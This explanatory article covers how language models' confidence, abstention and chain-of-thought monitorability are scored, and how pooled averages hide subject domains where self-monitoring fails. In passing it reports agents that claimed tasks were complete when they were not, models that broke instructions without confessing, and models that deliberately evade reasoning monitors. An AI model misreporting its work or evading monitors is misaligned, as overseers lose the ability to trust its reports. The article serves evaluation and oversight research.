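# Average trustworthiness scores and the domains where a model's self-monitoring fails

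## What is self-monitoring in a language model, and how is it scored?

Self-monitoring in a language model is the model's own assessment of its answers or conduct. For example, an agent can act alone when its confidence is at least 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and otherwise escalate, which means passing the case to a person, a tool or another model. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave a similar instruction to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions. They told the model to judge silently how likely its answer was to be right, to give the answer if that figure was above a threshold, and otherwise to output "5" to request advice from an all-knowing model. They varied the threshold from 0 to 100 in steps of ten.

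*Act or Escalate?* (2026) assigns a cost $c_w$ to acting on a wrong answer and a cost $c_\ell$ to the human labour of a review. An agent with probability $p$ of being right has an expected cost of $(1-p)c_w$ if it acts and $c_\ell$ if it escalates, so escalation has the lower expected cost whenever $p < 1 - c_\ell/c_w$. If the agent's confidence is a true probability, a threshold of 80 therefore suits a task where an error costs five times as much as a review.

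GPT-4o asked for help more readily than the stated threshold required. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve to its choices and found that, at a confidence of 80, it was as likely to ask for help as to answer when the threshold was only about 46. Google's Gemma 3 27B erred the other way, asking for help on fewer than 5% of questions under the same wording until the threshold reached 80. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), separates monitoring, in which a system judges its own performance, from control, in which it acts on that judgment. The escalating agent needs both. Developers' published scores mostly measure monitoring and usually average over many tasks, so they can look good even when the signal fails in a particular subject or kind of task.

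### The forms of self-monitoring

Stated confidence is a model's own estimate, given in words or numbers, of how likely its answer is to be right. Collecting it requires no access to the model's internals. Stated confidences tend to cluster near the top of the scale. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three open models and found that fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5. The confidences for wrong answers also clustered at high values.

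Token probabilities come from the process that generates the text. A language model writes in small pieces, or tokens, and computes a probability for each possible next one. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, takes the average logarithm of these probabilities over the $L$ tokens of an answer,

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(t_i \mid t_{<i}),$$

and treats a higher value as more confidence. A fluent wrong answer can score high on this measure. Token probabilities and stated confidence also carry partly different information: Kumaran and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4 between them, and each helped to predict when a model would decline to answer even after they had accounted for the other. P(True) is a hybrid. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, obtains it by asking the model in a fresh chat whether its earlier answer is correct and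 reading off the probability of the option that means yes.

Abstention is the choice not to answer, and a scoring rule has to assign it a score. Under the rule in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), with a threshold $\tau$, a correct answer earns $1-\tau$ points, a mistake loses $\tau$ and an abstention earns zero. At $\tau = 0.8$, a mistake loses four times as many points as a correct answer earns. If $p$ is the probability that the model's answer is correct, the expected score from answering is $p - \tau$, which is higher than the score for abstaining exactly when $p$ exceeds $\tau$.

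A model can abstain often without following such a rule. Moon tested 12 checkpoints of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and they responded to the wording of the prompt but hardly at all to the stakes. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the mean abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points.

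Self-monitoring can include admitting misconduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that, on request, follows its answer with a confession that lists the instructions it should have followed and reports whether it followed them. During training, a separate reward model grades the confession only for honesty. Each run has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the model complied and whether it confessed to a violation. Averaged over evaluations that OpenAI built to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure depends on how often the model misbehaves as well as how often it confesses, so a model that broke instructions in 4.4% of cases and never confessed would get the same score.

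A model's everyday progress reports are also self-assessments. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) cites agents that reported tasks as completed when the state of the system showed otherwise.

Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text that a model produces before its answer. A reader can sometimes find in it a doubt, a shortcut or an outside influence that is missing from the final answer. Because written reasoning is not a rating, it has to be scored differently from confidence.

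### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence scores can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. For example, 80% of the answers given with a confidence of 80 should be right. Discrimination is how reliably right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

Calibration doesn't determine how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose models A and B each answer ten questions and get seven right. Model A states 70% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the three errors. Model B states 95% on its seven right answers and 85% on its three wrong ones. It is badly overconfident, averaging 92% confidence against 70% accuracy, but someone who checks only the answers below 90% will find all three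 errors and no right answers.

Three formulas put numbers on this. Let $c_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $N$ answers into $B$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, with each bin weighted by its number of answers $n_b$:

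$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

With ten equal bins, all of model A's answers fall in one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.7, so its ECE is 0. Model B's answers fall in two bins, and its ECE is $0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.85 = 0.29$.

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

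Lower scores are better, and the score depends on both calibration and discrimination. Models A and B therefore get almost the same score, 0.21 and 0.22, even though they have opposite faults.

Type-2 AUROC is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. In the form that *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) gives, it runs over all pairs of one right and one wrong answer and counts a tie as half:

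$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_{+}N_{-}}\sum_{i:\,z_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,z_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

Here $N_{+}$ and $N_{-}$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers. A value of 0.5 means no signal, and a value below 0.5 means the signal is inverted. Model B ranks the right answer above the wrong one in all 21 of its pairs and scores 1, while Model A ranks them equally in all 21 and scores 0.5.

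Model A's pattern holds at any accuracy. If a model gets a share $a$ of its answers right and states a confidence of $a$ every time, all the answers land in one bin, and the ECE is $|a - a| = 0$. Every right answer ties with every wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.5. Wang and colleagues report AUROC alongside ECE because of this case, and *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point.

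Something close to it turns up in real data. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three signals on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Stated confidence, after a calibration step, had the lowest ECE: 0.033 with ten bins, against 0.068 for a signal that measured how far ten sampled answers agreed. It got there by staying near the overall accuracy, and in nine of the ten experimental cells it never rose above 0.50. The cost becomes visible when the Brier score is split into its parts (an identity that is exact when all answers in a bin share one confidence value):

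$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + a(1-a)$$

Reliability is the squared calibration gap, and resolution is the spread of the bins' accuracies around the overall accuracy $a$. Agreement among samples had twice the resolution of stated confidence (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence had the lower ECE, so a developer who chose by ECE alone would have picked the less informative signal.

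ECE also depends on the choice of bins. On the same 842 questions, a probe that read confidence from the models' internal activations had an ECE of 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with ten. Coarse bins can even hide the fact that a model is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. If a model states 71% confidence on seven right answers and 74% on three wrong ones, all ten fall into the bin from 70% to 80%. The mean confidence there is 0.719 and the accuracy is 0.70, so the ECE is only 0.019, but the AUROC is 0 because every wrong answer has higher confidence than every right one. Exact calibration would rule this out because accuracy would have to rise with confidence, but a low binned ECE does not rule it out.

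Training a model for calibration can fail to improve its discrimination. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, with a reward that included the negative of the Brier loss. Its calibration error (ECE) fell, but its discrimination (AUROC) did not rise, because the model only moved probability among a few frequently used confidence values.

AUROC partly reflects how good the model is at the task, so Cacioli also reports the M-ratio. This divides a measure of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers (meta-$d'$) by a measure of how well the underlying evidence does so ($d'$). A ratio of 1 means that confidence carries all the information in the evidence. Among four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Mistral-7B-Instruct had the highest AUROC, 0.861, and the lowest M-ratio, 0.852. AUROC is the relevant number for someone who only needs to know which answers to check,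 while the M-ratio helps show whether the same model's confidence could be improved.

### Scoring written reasoning

Monitorability is how well a reader of a model's written reasoning can detect a given property of its behaviour. The reader, or monitor, is usually another language model. A common test plants a hint in a question, such as a suggested answer, and asks the monitor to judge from the reasoning alone whether the hint swayed the result. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, ran tests of this kind on mathematics, code, science and general questions. They kept only the cases where the intervention changed the model's output at least 5% of the time, and scored the monitor with

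$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}.$$

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of clean cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 80% of the real cases and doesn't flag 90% of the clean ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

A monitor that flags a share $q$ of cases at random has a sensitivity of $q$ and a specificity of $1-q$. Its score is $q(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25. A monitor that never flags has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so it scores 0, even though its accuracy would be 95% if the hint mattered in 5% of cases.

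The ceiling of 0.25 for random flagging applies only to the simple product. A hint test can't show whether a particular answer came from the hint or would have been the same without it. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore estimates the minimum share of hinted answers that are due to the hint. It calculates sensitivity by dividing the monitor's flagging rate on hinted answers by that share, with a cap of 1. If a model gives the hinted answer 40% of the time with the hint and 20% without it, at least half of the hinted answers it gives with the hint are due to the hint. A monitor that flags half of all cases at random then has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.5, so it scores 0.5. A g-mean² of 0.5 can therefore be no better than chance under this formula, although it is well above chance under the simple product.

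In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score the text of a model's reasoning directly, on whether a human can follow it (legibility) and whether it contains everything a human would need to reach the same output (coverage). They intend this to complement tests against models that deliberately evade a monitor.

### Domains, pockets and the four states of a signal

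A domain is any set of tasks that share a subject, a language, a task type or a kind of misconduct. A model's confidence can closely match its accuracy in one domain and differ widely from it in another. After the training that Wang and colleagues describe, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on Math500, an easier set of mathematics problems, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

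Within a domain, a confidence signal can be good, informative but at the wrong level, absent, or inverted. The table illustrates each state with ten answers, seven right and three wrong, and shows what the agent with a threshold of 80 would do.

| State of the signal | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC | What the agent escalates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 on five right answers; 40 on the other two and on the three wrong ones | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 | Five answers, including all three errors |
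| Informative, wrong level | 95 on right answers, 85 on wrong ones | 0.29 | 0.22 | 1 | Nothing |
| Absent | 70 on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 | Everything |
| Inverted | 65 on right answers, 85 on wrong ones | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | The seven right answers and none of the errors |

A signal at the wrong level is the easiest to repair, since a new scale or threshold can make its information usable. Rescaling doesn't help when the signal is absent. An inverted signal is informative, but using it requires reversing the scale, and that takes enough checked answers to know that the domain is inverted. Until then, the agent does worse than it would by picking cases at random. Absent signals are fairly common in untrained agents. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) found that the step-by-step confidence of a Qwen2.5-7B agent predicted task outcomes at close to chance,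 until training raised the AUROC to between 0.68 and 0.85.

A pocket is a domain where the signal is absent or inverted even though the average score is good. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. Gemma 3 1B had an overall AUROC of 0.498, so its average score already showed that the signal was missing. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a respectable 0.712 overall and 0.889 on applied and professional subjects, but 0.485 in natural science.

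## How can a good average include a domain where the signal fails?

Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence can score well overall and fail in natural science because an overall AUROC compares right and wrong answers across subjects as well as within them, so it is not an average of the subject scores. Confidence can do well in the cross-subject comparisons even if it does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones within any subject. ECE can hide a failure because overconfidence in one subject can offset underconfidence in another.

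### Calibration errors that cancel

Suppose a model answers the same number of questions on geography and law and states 80% confidence every time. It gets 95% of the geography answers right and 65% of the law answers right. Its accuracy over the whole test is (0.95 + 0.65)/2 = 0.80, which matches its confidence, so its ECE is 0. Yet the model is underconfident by 0.15 in geography and overconfident by 0.15 in law.

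The errors cancel because ECE averages the gaps within a bin before it takes the absolute value. Let $n_{bd}$ be the number of answers from domain $d$ in bin $b$, and $n_d$ the number of answers in the whole domain. Then

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left|\sum_d \frac{n_{bd}}{n_b}\,(\text{acc}_{bd} - \text{conf}_{bd})\right| \;\le\; \sum_d \frac{n_d}{N}\,\text{ECE}_d .$$

If the same bins are used throughout, the pooled ECE is at most the average of the domains' ECEs, weighted by the number of answers in each domain. A high pooled ECE therefore means that at least one domain is badly calibrated, but the pooled ECE can be low even when a domain is badly calibrated.

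*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) explains that calibration is defined over all answers with the same confidence, so a model could be overconfident about academic citations, underconfident about the capitals of US states, and still perfectly calibrated overall. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) calls it grouping loss when a perfectly calibrated confidence is far from the true probability for certain types of question. In the geography and law example, the model's Brier score is 0.16, and it would improve to 0.1375 if the model stated 95% in geography and 65% in law. The difference of 0.0225 is the square of the 0.15 error in each subject.

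*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) reports partial cancellation in Laya, an open model that chooses among listed options and gives a probability for each. Khan and Misri tested Laya on 1,065 synthetic questions labeled by a language model, and grouped them by type and number of options. For choices among three to five options, mean confidence was 0.633 and accuracy was 0.687. For choices among eleven or more, mean confidence was 0.947 but accuracy was only 0.722. The pooled ECE was 0.073, while the plain average of the four groups' ECEs was 0.143.

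Cancellation explains only part of that difference. The rest comes from the choice of weights, since the plain average counts a group of 25 questions as much as a group of 681. A group's ECE is at least the gap between its mean confidence and its accuracy, so given the gaps that Khan and Misri report, the average ECE weighted by number of questions is at least 0.098. Cancellation therefore accounts for at least 0.025 of the difference.

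Perfect pooled calibration rules out an inverted signal over all answers, but it can still hide one within a domain. In this example, the model uses only two confidence levels:

| Subject | Right answers at 90% confidence | Right answers at 60% confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 300 of 300 | 150 of 300 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Law | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Both together | 360 of 400 | 240 of 400 | 0 | 0.70 |

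In law, the model is right less often when it is more confident, but a developer who saw only the bottom row would find perfect calibration and a respectable AUROC.

### Differences between domains that look like self-knowledge

Now suppose the model answers 500 questions in each subject. In geography it gets 450 right and 50 wrong, and states 90% confidence every time. In law it gets 250 right and 250 wrong, and states 60% every time. Because confidence is constant within each subject, the AUROC is 0.5 in both. The pooled AUROC compares all 700 right answers with all 300 wrong ones, which makes 210,000 pairs:

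| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Number of pairs | Result | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | Geography | 450 × 50 = 22,500 | Tie | 11,250 |
| Geography | Law | 450 × 250 = 112,500 | Right answer higher | 112,500 |
| Law | Geography | 250 × 50 = 12,500 | Wrong answer higher | 0 |
| Law | Law | 250 × 250 = 62,500 | Tie | 31,250 |
| Total | | 210,000 | | 155,000 |

The pooled AUROC is 155,000/210,000 = 0.74. More than half of the pairs match a right geography answer with a wrong law answer, and the right answer has the higher confidence in all of them because the model is more confident in geography, its better subject. A pooled score of 0.74 is therefore possible even if the model's confidence doesn't separate its right law answers from its wrong ones.

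Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes this split as

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers come from the same group. In the example, $\lambda$ is 85,000/210,000 = 0.40, the AUROC within subjects is 0.5 and the AUROC between them is 0.9.

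Each of Bulut's groups is a set of attempts by a model at one problem. If a test has only one attempt per problem, $\lambda$ is 0, and the pooled AUROC contains no comparison between a right and a wrong attempt at the same problem. This matters for claims that a probe of a model's internal activations can predict early whether an attempt will succeed. Bulut reconstructed one such probe, which reads the activations after four tokens, and got an AUROC of 0.849 when pooled but 0.496 within problems. A measure that used only how often the model solved each problem on its other attempts reached a pooled AUROC of 0.873 on 192,000 answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

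A program that predicts whether an agent's run will fail can also score well overall without distinguishing failed runs from successful runs of the same task. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026), more than 99.93% of the pairs of runs used to compute the pooled AUROC differed in task or model. On 80,036 coding runs, a predictor that used only each model's failure rate on each task scored 0.945 pooled and 0.5, or chance, within tasks. A predictor that used the first five turns of each run scored 0.686 pooled and 0.543 within tasks.

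An agent's stated confidence raises the same problem as these outside predictors. Hathidara trained an agent to predict its own success, then checked how much of the resulting AUROC came from a step's position in the run. A predictor given only the step number and output length scored 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799 in the three test environments, while the trained confidence scored 0.681, 0.722 and 0.850. With the influence of both factors removed, the trained confidence still scored 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811. Training therefore produced a real signal, though a weaker one than the pooled scores suggest.

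The relevant groups don't always have labels. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. Across all the benchmarks, the relation between confidence and performance collapsed after they removed the questions on which all the models agreed. Questions that every model gets right or every model gets wrong behave like an easy subject and an impossible one, and a model can rank them correctly without knowing anything about its particular abilities.

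Token probabilities show a milder version of this problem. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested four measures of certainty on five models. In all 20 combinations, certainty separated questions the model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong better than it separated right from wrong answers to the same question. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, it was close to chance at the second task.

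Differences between domains can also change which confidence measure looks best. Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, tested models on four sets of questions with sound, images or both. Accuracy ranged from about 0.4 on the hardest set to over 0.8 on the easiest. For the open model MiniCPM-o 4.5, one form of stated confidence had a pooled AUROC of 0.698, compared with 0.650 for a score computed from the model's written reasoning. When AUROC was averaged over the four sets instead, stated confidence scored 0.656, slightly below the reasoning score's 0.660. The model tended to state more confidence on the sets where it did better, which raised the pooled figure.

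### The weight of a small domain

A more detailed formula shows how little a single domain can contribute. Let $r_i$ be the share of all right answers that come from domain $i$, and $e_j$ the share of all errors that come from domain $j$. Let $A_{ij}$ be the AUROC for right answers from domain $i$ against errors from domain $j$. Then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_i \sum_j r_i\, e_j\, A_{ij}.$$

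Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, prove this by sorting the pairs by the two domains their members come from. The terms with $i = j$ measure discrimination within a domain, and the other terms measure it across domains. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on clinical machine learning, gives the version for two groups.

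If a domain has 10% of the right answers and 10% of the errors, then 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the pairs of a right answer and an error lie entirely within it. If the domain's own AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.20 and nothing else changed, the pooled AUROC would fall by 0.006. This could happen if the domain's confidences all lay in a narrow range that the model rarely used elsewhere, because reordering them within that range would hardly affect comparisons with other domains.

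Usually those comparisons would suffer too. Another 18% of the pairs match an answer from the small domain with one from elsewhere. Suppose the AUROC among all the other answers is 0.80. In the small domain, right answers have the confidences that wrong answers have elsewhere, and wrong answers have the confidences of right ones. The domain's own AUROC is then 0.20, and its comparisons with the other domains come out at 0.50. The pooled score is

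$$0.81 \times 0.80 + 0.18 \times 0.50 + 0.01 \times 0.20 = 0.74.$$

So a complete inversion in a tenth of the test lowers the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.74. A developer who had both figures might notice the drop, but one who saw only the 0.74 would have no reason to suspect an inversion.

The weight shrinks further as a test covers more subjects. If $K$ subjects have equal shares of right answers and errors, pairs within any one subject make up $1/K^2$ of all pairs, and same-subject pairs make up $1/K$ in total. If the 57 subjects of MMLU had equal shares, only 1.8% of the pairs would compare answers in the same subject, and any one subject would account for 0.03%. A high pooled AUROC on such a test may still reflect good discrimination within subjects, because confidence that tracks the chance of being right on each question also ranks answers from different subjects well. But the pooled figure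 can't distinguish that ability from a general sense of which subjects are hard.

Sudjianto and Liu note that the overall Brier score is the average of the domains' scores, weighted by their numbers of answers. If a domain has 10% of the answers, a rise in its Brier score from 0.15 to 0.45 adds 0.03 to the overall score. The overall score doesn't show whether the increase came from one domain or from a slight worsening in all of them.

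### Averages of domain scores

An evaluator can avoid comparisons between domains by scoring each domain separately and then averaging the scores, but the average can still hide a failure in one domain. Suppose a monitor reads a model's written reasoning in five domains and has a g-mean² of 0.90 in four of them and 0.10 in the fifth. The average is (4 × 0.90 + 0.10)/5 = 0.74. The fifth score is below the 0.25 that random flagging can reach. It could mean that the monitor catches one case in ten and raises no false alarms.

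The average of 0.74 gives every domain the same weight. If the average were weighted by number of cases and the other four domains had 100 cases each, it would be 0.86 with 20 cases in the fifth domain and 0.33 with 1,000. Weighting by cases is better for estimating performance on a mix of tasks like the one in the test. Equal weights keep a large domain from dominating the result, but they let a noisy score from a handful of cases count as much as a precise one.

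Pooling all the cases and calculating one g-mean² can give a very different result, because the score is sensitivity multiplied by specificity. For example, a hint test might cover two domains with 100 cases each. In the first domain, the hint sways the model in 90 cases, and the monitor flags all 100. In the second, the hint sways the model in 10 cases, and the monitor flags none. The monitor scores 0 in both domains, because its specificity is 0 in the first and its sensitivity is 0 in the second. Over all 200 cases, however, it flags 90 of the 100 cases where the hint swayed the model and only 10 of the 100 where it didn't, for a g-mean² of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The monitor can get this score just by recognising the domain, as the model in the geography and law example only has to be more confident in geography.

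### Simpson's paradox and the uses of a pooled score

In Simpson's paradox, a pattern that holds in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Edward H. Simpson described it in 1951, and Colin Blyth named it after him in 1972. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) uses the term Simpson's bias for any gap between a metric averaged over parts of the data and the same metric computed on the whole. Calibration errors that cancel out and the g-mean² of 0.81 are examples of this wider problem.

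Adding a second model turns the AUROC example into a true reversal. This model gets the same questions right and wrong as the first, but it states 60% confidence on right answers and 50% on wrong ones in geography, and 90% and 80% in law. Its AUROC is therefore 1 in each subject. When the subjects are pooled, however, it gives the wrong answer higher confidence in all 112,500 pairs that match a right geography answer with a wrong law answer. It ranks the other 97,500 pairs correctly, so its pooled AUROC is 0.46. This is below chance and far below the 0.74 of the first model, which has no signal in either subject. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes a similar case, in which an overall AUROC of 0.5 hides real discrimination within subgroups.

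A model's pooled AUROC changes with the mix of tasks, even if its behaviour within each domain stays the same. The first model scores 0.74 when half of the questions are about geography. It would score 0.65 if geography made up 90% of the questions, and 0.57 if geography made up 10%.

Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, looked for reversals of this kind in real data. They compared 35 measures of uncertainty in pairs, using 11,019 saved answers by Stable LM 2 12B to four question sets. In the held-out half of the data, one measure beat the other on each of the four sets in 239 comparisons. In 66 of these, the other measure scored higher on some mix of the four sets.

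All 66 reversals disappeared after Movahhedrad and colleagues converted each measure's scores to ranks within each question set, so the reversals came from differences in scale between the sets. The result also depends on how answers are marked. Of 62 reversals the researchers found in the first half of the data, only 13 held up in the second half under all three of their methods of marking answers right or wrong.

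A pooled score is legitimate when one threshold applies to a stable mix of tasks and only the total error matters. The model in the earlier example states 80% confidence everywhere but is right on 95% of geography questions and 65% of law questions. If the two subjects are equally common and an error costs five times as much as a review, acting on an answer costs on average 0.20 × 5 = 1 review. That average is correct for the total, although the cost is 0.25 reviews in geography and 1.75 in law. If the mix shifts to 80% law questions, accuracy falls to 71% and the average cost rises to 1.45 reviews. Even with a stable mix, reviewing every law answer and acting on every geography answer would reduce the cost to 0.625 reviews per question, a saving that can't be found from the pooled score alone.

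For AUROC, Movahhedrad and colleagues recommend the pooled score when one ranking covers all tasks, and the average of the separate scores when each task has its own ranking. In the example with a pooled AUROC of 0.74, suppose a firm can review 500 of the 1,000 answers. If it reviews those with the lowest confidence, it will check all the law answers and find 250 of the 300 errors, compared with about 150 if it chose at random. Confidence helps here because it differs between the subjects, although knowing the model's accuracy in each subject would help just as much. If geography and law each had their own reviewer with time for 250 answers, confidence would not help either reviewer choose which answers to check, and the relevant AUROC would be the average of the separate scores, 0.5.

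Knowing which questions are hard can also save computation. Zhou and colleagues used certainty early in a response to decide how many answers to sample for each question, and certainty near the end to weight the answers' votes. Compared with a majority vote over 256 answers, this used 82.4% fewer tokens and raised accuracy from 78.71% to 79.54%. Deciding whether to stop a run already under way, however, requires distinguishing runs that will succeed from runs that will fail on the same task. In simulations by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, stopping runs early helped only when the AUROC within tasks reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93, but the early monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

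## Does stated confidence work equally well in every subject?

Stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better in some subjects than in others. In the Metacognitive Profile Atlas, Cacioli found an average AUROC of 0.750 on applied and professional subjects such as law, medicine and accounting, but only 0.655 on formal reasoning. Gaps between languages can be wider than this gap between subjects. Confidence is also a poor guide to whether an answer is right on questions that some models get right and others get wrong, whatever the subject.

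### Six domains of one test

Cacioli sorted 56 of the 57 MMLU subjects into six domains in advance and drew 250 questions from each domain, for a total of 1,500. In March and April 2026, 33 models from developers including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek answered the questions, each in a fresh conversation. The prompt asked for an answer and then a confidence rating, with no instruction to reason first. Sixteen models have fewer than 1,500 usable answers, mostly because their runs timed out, which leaves 46,157 answers across all models. These figures come from the second version of the Atlas. The first version, whose results still circulate, also counted 985 confidence values that the models had never stated.

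| Domain | Mean AUROC | Models with their best score here | Models with their worst score here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 | 0 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities and comprehension | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

The mean score exceeds the chance level of 0.5 by 0.250 in applied subjects and by 0.155 in formal reasoning, a 38% smaller margin. Scores also vary considerably across models. Social and moral questions have the third-highest mean, but more models had their worst score there than in any other domain.

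A Friedman test, which ranks the six domains within each model, showed that the rankings were more alike across models than chance would explain (p < 0.0001), but only loosely so (0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1). They were mostly consistent at the top and bottom but not in the middle. Cacioli then compared all 15 pairs of domains, using the Holm correction to account for the differences that would look significant by luck in so many tests. Four differences remained significant. Applied subjects scored higher than natural science and formal reasoning (both p < 0.0001), social and moral questions (p = 0.005) and the humanities (p = 0.011). Their lead over factual recall was not significant (p = 0.14), and there was no detectable difference between natural science and formal reasoning.

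Difficulty does not explain this order in any simple way. Applied questions were the hardest of the six domains, with an average accuracy of 82.8%, and had the best confidence signal. Humanities questions were the easiest, at 92.2%, and ranked fourth on confidence signal. Within individual models, the correlation between a domain's accuracy and its AUROC was 0.01. Cacioli notes that the mix of questions in a domain could still matter. But an ordinary benchmark's table of accuracy by subject would not have shown where confidence was weak.

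The models differ more than the domains do. Overall AUROC runs from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude's lowest domain score, 0.704 in the humanities, is still above the average for formal reasoning. For someone who needs usable confidence on formal problems, the choice of model may therefore matter more than the domain's general weakness.

### Failures in single models

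An average of 0.655 means the signal is weak but present. Some models, however, had no detectable signal in one domain even though their overall score looked acceptable. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.712 overall but has the widest spread in the Atlas, from 0.889 on applied questions to 0.485 in natural science.

The evidence for this example is thin, because the run stopped after 981 of the 1,500 questions and the science score rests on seven errors among 171 answers. The score may reflect a pattern in which the model gave its top rating to all seven errors and to 159 of its 164 right answers. Each error would then tie with those 159 right answers and rank above the other five, giving an AUROC of 159/(2 × 164) = 0.485. A reviewer who checked every answer below the top rating would read five right answers and find none of the errors.

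Other models had similar gaps, based on more errors. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, scored 0.818 on applied questions but 0.539 on formal reasoning, where it made 41 errors. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.758 on applied questions and 0.503 on social and moral ones, where it also made 41 errors. The weak domain therefore varies by model. Cacioli treats all such profiles as exploratory, because a single model's profile changes considerably from one half of the questions to the other. The low scores may mark pockets where self-monitoring fails, but the order of the domains across all 33 models is the firmer result.

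Overall AUROC can rise from one generation of models to the next because the newer model gives its errors lower confidence, or because it no longer makes the errors that the older model was confident about. To separate the two, Cacioli tested the newer model on the questions that the older one got wrong with a confidence of at least 70. Between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, overall AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.771. Gemma 4 answered 82.6% of those questions correctly, but on the ones it still got wrong, its confidence was only 2.7 points lower, a difference that could be chance. Between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798. The newer Opus corrected only 35% of the confident errors, but its confidence on the rest fell by 7.9 points. For a user who wants a warning about the errors that remain, only the Opus change is an improvement in self-monitoring.

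### Small models and open-ended questions

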